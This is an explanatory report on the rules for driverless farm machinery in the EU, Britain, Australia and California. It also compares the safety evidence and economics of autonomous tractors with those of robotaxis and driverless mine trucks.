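The European Union mainly controls which driverless machines manufacturers may sell, whereas California restricts how farms use them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before it goes on the market, including new ones for machines that work without a driver. Britain and Australia have voluntary codes that advise farmers on using driverless machines.

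The regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety, still gave that date in August 2026 in its *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Many position papers sent to the European Commission asked for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements, but in April the Commission foresaw no delay, according to its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

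### Fences or sensors

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it carries out all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". The manufacturer must protect people by having the machine work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, by fitting it with devices intended to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or by doing both if the risk assessment requires it.

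Enclosing a field is rarely practical. A square field of 20 hectares has a perimeter of about 1.8 kilometres, and a boundary on a digital map would not keep anyone out. Most field machines will therefore depend on sensors, and the regulation does not specify how often those sensors may miss a person. If current technology cannot fully meet the regulation's requirements, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

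The regulation also requires autonomous machines with what it calls "self-evolving behaviour" to record data on the safety decisions their software makes, and the data must remain available for a year. These records could show why a robot failed to stop for someone. However, buyers and researchers would not normally see them, because they are kept only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks.

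### What the remote supervisor may do

Where relevant, an autonomous machine must have a "supervisory function", which sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, but the machine must not be able to work when the function is inactive. A robot that loses its data link might therefore have to stop, whereas AGCO's OutRun kit could continue with a stored map. The regulation does not specify how long an interruption must last before the function counts as inactive.

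The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. If a robot stops for an empty feed sack, the supervisor can restart it but cannot use the supervisory function to steer it around the sack. After a remote restart, the robot's control system must still perform its safety functions by itself. This protects anyone the supervisor has overlooked on the screen, but it could prevent the supervisor from clearing a false stop if the sensors keep mistaking dust for a person.

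The supervisory function must allow remote commands only while the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen. Stopping is one of those commands, so if read literally, the provision would prevent a supervisor whose video failed from stopping the machine remotely. The machine would then depend on its own sensors or on a separate emergency stop.

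The European Union sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, but it requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" as far as possible. Member states may add their own rules on use, so one country could require a supervisor at the edge of the field while its neighbour allows supervision from home.

### How a field robot gets its CE mark

The CE mark is the manufacturer's statement that a product meets the applicable EU requirements. The product might be, for example, a battery-powered robot that hoes weeds between rows of sugar beet at up to 5 km/h.

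The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, which must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching under the robot to free a stone from a hoe. It must first try to remove each hazard, then protect people from what remains, and only then rely on warnings and training. Limiting the robot's speed is an example of the first step. With the delay and braking assumed earlier for the ISO 18497 table, the robot must detect someone walking towards it from about 3 metres away, but at 10 km/h it would need more than 6 metres.

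Next, the manufacturer chooses which standards to follow. A robot that meets standards cited in the EU's Official Journal has a presumption of conformity. By April 2026 the Commission had nearly finished checking about 670 standards written for the old directive. It planned to restrict some of them where they did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

The manufacturer then compiles a technical file with evidence such as the risk assessment, drawings and test results, and keeps it for at least ten years. If the file includes source code, national authorities can demand to see the code when they need it to check compliance.

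For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own design, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. If an outside assessor has to approve the whole robot, the assessor's identification number follows the mark. A buyer can see from the number that an outside assessor was involved, but not which conditions the assessor tested.

Later changes can restart the process. If someone other than the original manufacturer makes a change that increases the risk and requires new protective devices and alterations to the safety controls, that person generally takes on the manufacturer's duties. A farm business that added driverless controls to an old combine might take on these duties. Software updates that the manufacturer planned from the start do not count as this kind of change.

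### When a camera needs an outside assessor

A notified body, which is an outside assessor, must approve any safety system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This could apply to a robot that uses a camera and a neural network to recognise people. If the safety system is built into the robot, the notified body has to examine only that system.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that is trained before sale and then frozen, a method many manufacturers use. A manufacturer could argue that a frozen network's behaviour no longer evolves because it does not learn in the field. Intertek (2025), a testing company, counts frozen networks as self-evolving because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek would gain business if more machines needed tests, but its reading is the cautious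 one for a manufacturer that wants to avoid a dispute.

The answer also depends on whether the manufacturer buys the detection system or builds its own. Separately sold devices for detecting people are on a second list. Their makers may assess them without outside help only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. On a plain reading, this gives four outcomes for a frozen network:

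| | Frozen networks count as self-evolving | They do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Detection system sold separately | Outside assessor | Outside assessor, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| System built into the robot by its manufacturer | Outside assessor for that system | Manufacturer's own assessment |

The second row means that, under the narrower interpretation, a robot maker could approve its own camera system, but a specialist selling an identical system would probably need an outside assessor because standards on AI are still incomplete.

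The Commission is writing a guide to the regulation, which should help but will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous machines were still unfinished in autumn 2026, months before the regulation was due to apply.

An assessor can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or check an individual machine. None of these routes sets a pass mark for detecting people, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same camera.

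### The 2026 change to the AI Act

A camera that protects people could also have come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. To avoid applying two sets of technical requirements to one machine, an EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026 largely exempts machinery from the AI Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems. It also requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

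*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new wording. The added requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Incident reports could be especially useful for farm machines because ordinary accident records rarely show whether a machine was driverless.

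Industry and worker advocates disagree about the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a technology trade group, estimates that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* warns that it could weaken protection. The same law postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products until August 2028, so moving machinery out of those rules did not by itself create a gap in protection before then. Whether protection weakens afterwards depends on what the Commission writes.

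### Why tractors follow a different law

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to tractors covered by the EU's tractor law, Regulation 167/2013, but it does apply to machinery mounted on them. The tractor law uses type-approval, in which a public authority certifies a model against set requirements. These requirements cover workplace safety as well as road use, according to *The history of EU type approval for tractors* by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers.

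A driverless tractor therefore needs outside approval, but that approval does not necessarily include an outside test of how well the tractor detects people. CEMA's *Assessment of Regulation 167/2013 on agricultural vehicles (Mother Regulation) is released* reports that a review of the tractor law considered it too early to set road requirements for autonomous tractors.

A machine's speed and use can determine which of the two laws applies. EUR-Lex's *Safe agricultural and forestry vehicles* describes a tractor as a wheeled or tracked vehicle that can exceed 6 km/h and is designed for jobs such as pulling and pushing. The imagined weeding robot is too slow to qualify, but a faster version that pulled ordinary implements might count as a tractor even without a cab. It is less clear which law applies to retrofit kits, because the Machinery Regulation also excludes systems designed for tractors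 if the tractor law covers them.

### Machines of different makes

A tractor and its implement often come from different companies and may fall under different laws, but they have to stop together. If the tractor stops because its cameras detect a person, the blades of a mower behind it must stop too. When machines are designed to work together, the Machinery Regulation requires their stop controls to stop all related equipment that could be dangerous.

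VDMA, the German machinery manufacturers' association, and AEF, an international industry body for farm electronics, are doing preparatory work on person detection and on connecting machines of different makes. AEF already runs compatibility tests for ISOBUS, the shared data connection between tractors and implements. A baler can use it to stop a compatible tractor while ejecting a bale. For driverless work, the stop command must also arrive reliably and in time. Industry guidelines could lead to common tests, but they would give manufacturers a presumption of conformity only if they became part of a standard that the EU had cited.

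### What the codes ask of farmers

The Australian code came first. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) draws on an earlier code for driverless mining in Western Australia and includes input from AGCO, John Deere and other manufacturers. Rohan Rainbow, who led the work, called it a "surrogate for regulation" developed by industry, as Harper Adams University's *Code of Practice for autonomous crop equipment planned* reports. The code gives farmers broad duties and leaves many of the details to them:

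| | What the farm should do | What the farm must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Keep out people, animals and other vehicles, and brief staff before they enter the autonomous operating zone | How to close off an unfenced field |
| Signs | Control entry points and put signs at exits | What the signs say and how many it needs |
| Supervision | Check that workers are competent, monitor the workplace and report equipment failures | How near the supervisor stays and how many machines one person watches |
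| Moving between fields | Keep the machine in a human operator's full view and control on public roads | How to move it safely along private tracks |
| Emergencies | Plan how to shut down the machine and isolate the zone, and hold drills with everyone on site | How quickly someone must be able to respond |

The code's overall aim is for driverless work to be at least as safe as conventional work, even if communications fail. No single farm could show this from its accident record, because serious accidents are too rare. But a farmer can check whether visitors ignore the signs and whether staff know how to stop the machine.

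Britain's code, BS 8646, followed in 2023, after a 2020 discussion about adapting the Australian draft. BMTA's *New BSI guidance on safe and secure use of crop robots* (2023) lists similar subjects, including risk management, training, farm planning, hazard controls and emergencies. BSI's *Use of autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture* (2023) is written mainly for owners and operators. The Australian code is free, but farmers have to buy the British one, which may discourage smaller farms from reading it.

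Evidence that farmers follow either code is hard to find. A 2024 survey of Australian grain growers found that challenges still included "uncertainty about safety responsibilities", according to Trade Farm Machinery (2025), three years after the Australian code had set out those responsibilities for manufacturers, importers, distributors and owners. The survey does not show how many growers had read the code. In 2024 the code's sponsors extended their partnership by three years, partly to raise awareness of autonomous machinery, Grain Central's *TMA, GPA, SPAA renew partnership around autonomous code* (2024) reports.

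The Australian code is voluntary but can still matter after an accident. It notes that courts may use codes of practice as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and how they could reasonably have controlled it. The code's weight may depend on official endorsement. GroundCover's *Autonomous agriculture just a step away* reported that the code was with Western Australia's government for endorsement.

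### Judging the machine or governing its use

Pre-sale checks are best for things a farmer cannot judge, such as whether a neural network recognises a crouching person or whether a brake fault leaves the robot moving. One good test can also protect people on thousands of farms. But an assessor cannot know that a particular beet field has a footpath along one side, or that children cut through it after school.

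The farmer knows both, and can reroute the robot or run it at another time. These measures help even when the sensors are poor, because they keep the robot away from people. But they depend on people following the plan every day, including during a rushed harvest, and the codes don't provide for inspectors to check.

Both approaches rely on the manufacturer's instructions. The European Union requires manufacturers to describe the areas where an autonomous machine is meant to travel and work, as well as its danger zones. The Australian code asks owners to follow the manufacturer's specifications and assess their own site. A farmer can apply a slope limit by measuring the slope, but a vague warning about dust is much harder to apply.

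Under the Australian code, owners should record incidents and investigate them with the manufacturer or distributor, and manufacturers should monitor how their machines perform in the field. A manufacturer that learns its robot repeatedly fails to detect people beside tall beet could then correct the fault on every farm. The code does not require owners or manufacturers to publish their findings.

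## Why driverless cars have advanced further than driverless tractors

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have a far larger public safety record than any farm machine. Their lead is recent. Tractors steered themselves long before cars did, and by 2022 driverless farm robots had probably worked about as many hours as robotaxis. Robotaxis then spread quickly on busy streets, where the law requires their operators to report crashes. Most driverless farm machines still do one job for part of the year, and their makers publish almost nothing about safety.

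### Where farms were ahead

According to US Department of Agriculture surveys, autosteer guided tractors on 58% of American corn acreage by 2016. General Motors began selling Super Cruise, its hands-free system for motorways, in 2017. Driverless orchard sprayers also had paying customers before Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless service to the general public in 2020.

Robots from the Australian company SwarmFarm had worked for 55,000 hours by July 2022, according to its co-founder (Bate, 2022, *One Million Acres Covered*). Waymo passed its first million driverless miles about six months later. Those miles took about 67,000 hours, assuming an average of 15 miles an hour including waits at traffic lights.

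The gap opened after that. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, or about 18 million hours at the same speed. The largest published total for farm machines is the 500,000 hours that John Deere claimed for GUSS sprayers in August 2025. Waymo's cars now drive about 50 million miles every three months, which takes nearly seven times as many hours as the GUSS fleet had worked in total by then.

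SwarmFarm may not be far behind GUSS. GrowAG's *SwarmFarm Robotics*, an undated company profile, gives more than 150,000 hours and 2.3 million acres. QIC's *SwarmFarm Robotics Redefining farming with autonomy*, an investor's page, gives more than 7 million acres. At the rates in the earlier accounts, that would have taken roughly 400,000 hours. The page also lists more than 300,000 "farming hours saved", but that is an estimate of farmers' time, not the hours the robots worked.

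Waymo sells rides rather than cars, and Quartz (2026) notes that its vehicles keep to urban roads mapped in advance, so its success does not mean that driverless cars in general have arrived. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts its public service at 14 cities. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites California regulators' data showing 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, but nearly half the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger, so its business is less well proven than its driving.

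### What each industry publishes

Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, including many that cause only minor damage. Anyone can divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers.

Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. About three of Waymo's crashes involved a serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance. The 3.77 figure includes an upward adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are missing from police records. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%.

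Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026) provides a check on Waymo's safety record from outside the company. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. They read reports of driverless car crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

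The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. The institute found a reduction of 35% there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. The analyses count different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Either difference could explain some of the disagreement. The crash reports are public, so other researchers can investigate it.

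Farm machine makers publish acres, hours and numbers of machines, but no matching count of injuries, collisions or close calls, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from their figures. Some makers may have excellent safety records, but a buyer cannot tell them from makers with poor ones.

### What 500,000 hours can prove

A period without accidents still puts a limit on how dangerous a machine can be. If deaths happen independently at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

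r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to farm machines and compares the result with the death rate among American farmers and ranchers, about one per 10.3 million hours worked. The calculation assumes that nobody died in the hours listed, but the companies' totals don't show whether that is true.

| Hours without a death | Upper limit on the death rate | Compared with American farmers and ranchers |
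|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (rough estimate for Deere's tillage pilot) | 1 per 500 hours | About 20,000 times as high |
| 500,000 (GUSS sprayers) | 1 per 167,000 hours | About 60 times as high |
| 31 million | 1 per 10.3 million hours | The same |
| 62 million | 1 per 20.6 million hours | Half |

The GUSS sprayers may be much safer than the limit in the table, but they haven't run for enough hours to show it. They would need about 30 million more hours without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the ordinary farm rate. At 1,000 hours per machine per year, that would take more than 120 years with 250 machines, or about six years with 5,000. One death in that time would raise the total required from 31 million hours to about 49 million.

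Even these figures are optimistic. The farm death rate covers every cause of death, so a fair target for machines would be lower, and meeting it would take longer to prove. Waymo has a milder version of the same problem. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo's evidence is much stronger for injuries, which are more common.

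Farm machine makers could also learn more from injuries than from deaths. American farms record roughly four injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, or about one per 50,000 hours. If GUSS could show that its sprayers had worked 500,000 hours without an injury, the upper limit on their injury rate would be one per 167,000 hours, less than a third of the rate for farms. The comparison would be rough, because many farm injuries involve lifting or ladders and many go unrecorded. Still, the sprayers have worked long enough for an injury count to be worth publishing.

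Close calls would provide evidence sooner still. If a machine had one every 1,000 hours and a software update halved the rate, there would be about 50 close calls in the 50,000 hours before the update and about 25 in the 50,000 hours after it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. Researchers would need more than 500 million hours before the update and as many after it to see the same numbers of deaths at the ordinary farm rate.

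This works only if close calls rise and fall with serious accidents, and if a second set of cameras or an observer detects the close calls that the machine misses. Encounter records like those Shutske proposed could be used to count the number of close calls.

### Why slow machines in empty fields have not settled the matter

Tractors should be easier to automate than cars because they are slow, face no oncoming traffic, and usually work in fields with nobody else present. A driverless machine working alone behind a locked gate is unlikely to hurt anyone, even if its sensors are poor.

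The GUSS sprayers' clean record is weak evidence of how well their sensors protect people. Suppose people were close enough to be at risk during 1% of the sprayers' 500,000 hours. Only 5,000 hours would then have tested the sensors, and the upper limit on the death rate would be one per 1,700 hours with somebody nearby. Waymo's cars, by contrast, encounter pedestrians all day. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance.

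Low speed also offers less protection than it seems, because farm machines are heavy. A 15-tonne tractor at 20 km/h has about as much kinetic energy as a 2.3-tonne car at 50 km/h, and it may be pulling a row of steel blades.

To work beside fruit pickers, a machine would need evidence that even a million hours of night spraying could not provide.

### What mine trucks add to the comparison

The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put driverless mine trucks into commercial service in 2008, more than a decade before Waymo opened to the public. These trucks help to separate the possible explanations because they weigh far more than farm tractors and drive on rough dirt roads in dust and rain, but otherwise operate under very different conditions.

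A mining company controls who enters the site. It can fit a transmitter to every vehicle with a driver, so that the driverless trucks receive those vehicles' positions, and build its own radio network. The trucks repeat the same routes between the digger and the dump almost around the clock. Shutske adds that mining and construction companies began with slow, controlled trials.

The mines' safety record is harder to judge. The machinery makers' trade group claims more than 90 million miles with no reported incidents, yet in 2014 a driverless truck collided with a water truck with a driver at a mine in Western Australia. The group may have meant only injuries, or counted only some mines. The total means little without a definition of an incident.

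Mining shows that dust, mud and heavy machinery need not prevent the commercial use of driverless machines. Farms and mines differ more in how many hours each machine works and how tightly the owner controls the site, so these differences should count for more in explaining the gap.

### A tractor works too few hours

The main commercial obstacle is probably that tractors work so few hours a year. A robotaxi on the road for 12 hours a day works about 4,400 hours a year. A tillage tractor is busy for some weeks in autumn and spring, and Pottinger's tractor in Kentucky planted his corn in ten and a half days.

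AGCO's OutRun kit, for example, costs $125,000 to $135,000 over five years. If a farmer uses it for 400 hours a year, that is $63 to $68 an hour, more than twice the $30 wage in the Indiana study. If the kit worked as many hours as the robotaxi, it would cost about $6 an hour.

Short seasons also slow development. If Deere's engineers find a fault in November, they may have to wait until spring to test the fix in ordinary farm work, while Waymo can test a software change on the same streets the next day.

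The machines that have lasted fit this explanation. GUSS sprayers have averaged about 2,000 hours each, and Thorvald returns to the same strawberries about once a week. McCullough's *Robots gather Florida sweetness* describes U.S. Sugar's fleet of driverless Deere tractors, which can work 24 hours a day and are used across 255,000 acres (about 103,000 hectares) in Florida. A single owner with that much land and such long working days is more like a mining company than a family farm.

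### Every crop and implement is another product

A robotaxi company can offer much the same service in every city. Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the same time, although each city needs its own maps and tests. A tractor maker that automates tillage still has to automate planting, and that work may differ from one planter brand to another.

The planter support that Sabanto added in November 2026, for example, is for the third generation of one manufacturer's controls, High Plains Journal reports. It does not cover balers or potato harvesters. A robotaxi has no equivalent of these implements. Its passengers get in on their own, and if they leave a door open, the car can wait.

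Developers may also have to start again when they change the tractor. *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program* (Martin, 2026) describes how Kubota and Agtonomy, which had already worked together on driverless tractors, began a new pilot in October 2026 with a low-profile model for orchards and nut groves. The planned jobs include spraying, mowing and cultivation, each of which needs its own tests.

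All this divides an already small market. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, but only a few tens of thousands of tractors with 100 horsepower or more. The contrast between Monarch's general-purpose tractor and GUSS's single-purpose sprayer supports this explanation most directly.

Because ground and crops vary, a system that works in one place is harder to reuse elsewhere, and its test results may not apply there. This variety holds farm machines back more than rough ground does, since driverless mine trucks cope with rough ground.

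### Money, signal and repairs

Farm robot companies have raised far less money than robotaxi companies. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single funding round in 2024, about 42 times Monarch's record $133 million. AgriTechTomorrow's *SwarmFarm Raises $30M AUD to Untether Farm Productivity from Machine Size* reports that SwarmFarm raised A$30 million (about US$20 million) in 2025. An Australian public investor, CEFC (2025), provided A$7 million of that. Saga Robotics, the maker of Thorvald, had raised just over $44 million in total by October 2025, according to AgTechNavigator.

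A shortage of money is partly a result of the small market, since investors expect less from a product that few farms can use. It also does not explain why the large manufacturers have been slow. Deere spends more than $2 billion a year on research and development across all its products, yet its driverless tillage business still appears to be small. Monarch raised more than $240 million before it closed.

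Poor data coverage is a nuisance for driverless tractors. FarmingUK has reported that just 17% of farmers have a reliable mobile signal across their farms. This survey figure depends on who answered and what they considered reliable, and it does not show how many could use satellite internet. A lost connection can delay the work, but it does not make the tractor worse at detecting a person. Better coverage would therefore do more for convenience and cost than for the central safety problem.

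Repairs and support matter more for driverless tractors than for driverless cars. Waymo owns its fleet, so its own staff can clean the sensors and take a faulty car out of service. A farmer who buys a driverless tractor relies on a dealer who may be an hour away, often in a week when the dealer's other customers are busy too. Martin lists service, training and technical help among the factors that will decide whether growers adopt Kubota's system.

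Saga Robotics comes closest to Waymo's arrangement with its robots in California, which it continues to own. It also monitors its British fleet from an operations centre staffed around the clock. Keeping ownership puts the risk of a breakdown on the company that can fix it, but this model suits a light robot with regular work better than a large tractor that every farm in the district wants in the same fortnight.

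### How much the law explains

The law explains the missing evidence on driverless tractors better than it explains why there are so few of them. California has the strictest rule on driverless tractors of any state, yet Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 55% of Waymo's driverless miles. The state regulated the cars by letting companies test them in stages, with a safety driver at first, and requiring reports as they moved on to driverless service.

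California offers only experimental variances for tractors that work near employees. A staged permit like the one for cars would probably have produced more evidence about machines working near people. But large driverless tractors are still rare in Illinois and Iowa too, which have no such rule. Repealing California's rule would therefore help makers of vineyard and vegetable machines much more than makers of tillage tractors.

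### What farmers want, and what they will pay for

Weak demand is the explanation with the poorest evidence. In December 2026 FarmingUK covered a report that the technology company Hexagon produced with experts from machinery manufacturers. The report lists high prices, poor connectivity, a lack of skills and farmers' scepticism as obstacles. Hexagon sells positioning equipment for driverless machines, including an AgXeed tractor, and AgXeed contributed to the report. The list is plausible, but it reflects what the industry believes about farmers and does not measure how many farmers hold these views.

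A useful survey of farmers' interest in autonomy would specify the job, the price and the amount of supervision, and would report small and large farms separately. Asking only whether farmers are "interested in autonomy" would not settle the question, because many would accept a machine that rolls a field for a small fee but reject a $70,000 kit for planting.

Farmers have widely adopted autosteer, which suggests that they do not object to automation as such. Autosteer reduces overlap and fatigue on nearly every pass. Removing the driver saves wages, but in the Indiana model, even under the most favourable assumptions, it was worthwhile only where labour cost more than $44 an hour. Many farmers may be holding back because driverless machines would not save them enough to justify the price, which would change if the machines became cheaper or farmers could no longer hire drivers.

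The Hexagon report predicts that hybrid machines will come first, with farmers driving the tractor to the field and then switching to autonomous work. This avoids autonomous driving on public roads and keeps the tractor useful for other jobs. However, somebody still has to travel to every field, so hybrid machines will save less labour than fully driverless ones would.

### The nine cases compared

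Most machines in regular commercial use do one narrow job, away from people, with somebody watching or on call. The grain cart is a partial exception because it works among a harvest crew. None of the nine cases includes a measurement of how often a machine now on sale fails to detect people in its normal working conditions.

| Case | Task | People present | Supervision | Evidence of safety | Outcome |
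|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deere and OutRun tillage | Loosening soil | Rarely | Remote | Makers' accounts of the sensors; no published miss rate | Deere kit on sale; OutRun tillage launch expected in late 2026 |
| ISO 18497 | Safe design of automated farm machines | Depends on the machine | Depends on the machine | Requires tests and simulation, but sets no pass mark for detection | Current edition published in 2024; voluntary |
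| Osnabrück test stand | Measuring detection in real weather | A child-sized dummy | Automatic test runs | Measured, but on a flat base at short range | A method for selecting sensors |
| Thorvald | Ultraviolet treatment at night | Few | Operations centre, and staff in some fields | Models with assumed detection rates | More than 150 robots in 2025 |
| Grain carts and kiwifruit robot | Hauling grain; picking fruit | Harvest crew; researchers | Combine driver; researchers | No published miss rate for carts; measured detection for the research robot | Carts on limited sale; picking robot never met its target |
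| Kentucky farm | Planting | Mainly at refills and checks | Farmer with a tablet and about four checks a day | One season, with no detection data | Crop planted, except corners that people finished |
| GUSS and Monarch | Orchard spraying; general tractor work | Few near GUSS, except at refills; varied for Monarch | One person for up to eight GUSS sprayers; varied for Monarch | Hours of use, without accident rates | GUSS now belongs to Deere; Monarch closed |
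| California's operator rule | All self-propelled farm machines | Applies where employees are at risk | Operator at the controls | Monarch's trial, with no workers in the fields | Rule unchanged |
| European regulation; British and Australian codes | Machines before sale; their use on farms | Sensors or barriers must protect people; farms should control access | Limited remote commands; monitoring by the farm | Maker's file, sometimes with an outside assessor; no pass mark for detection | Regulation due to apply in January 2027; codes voluntary |
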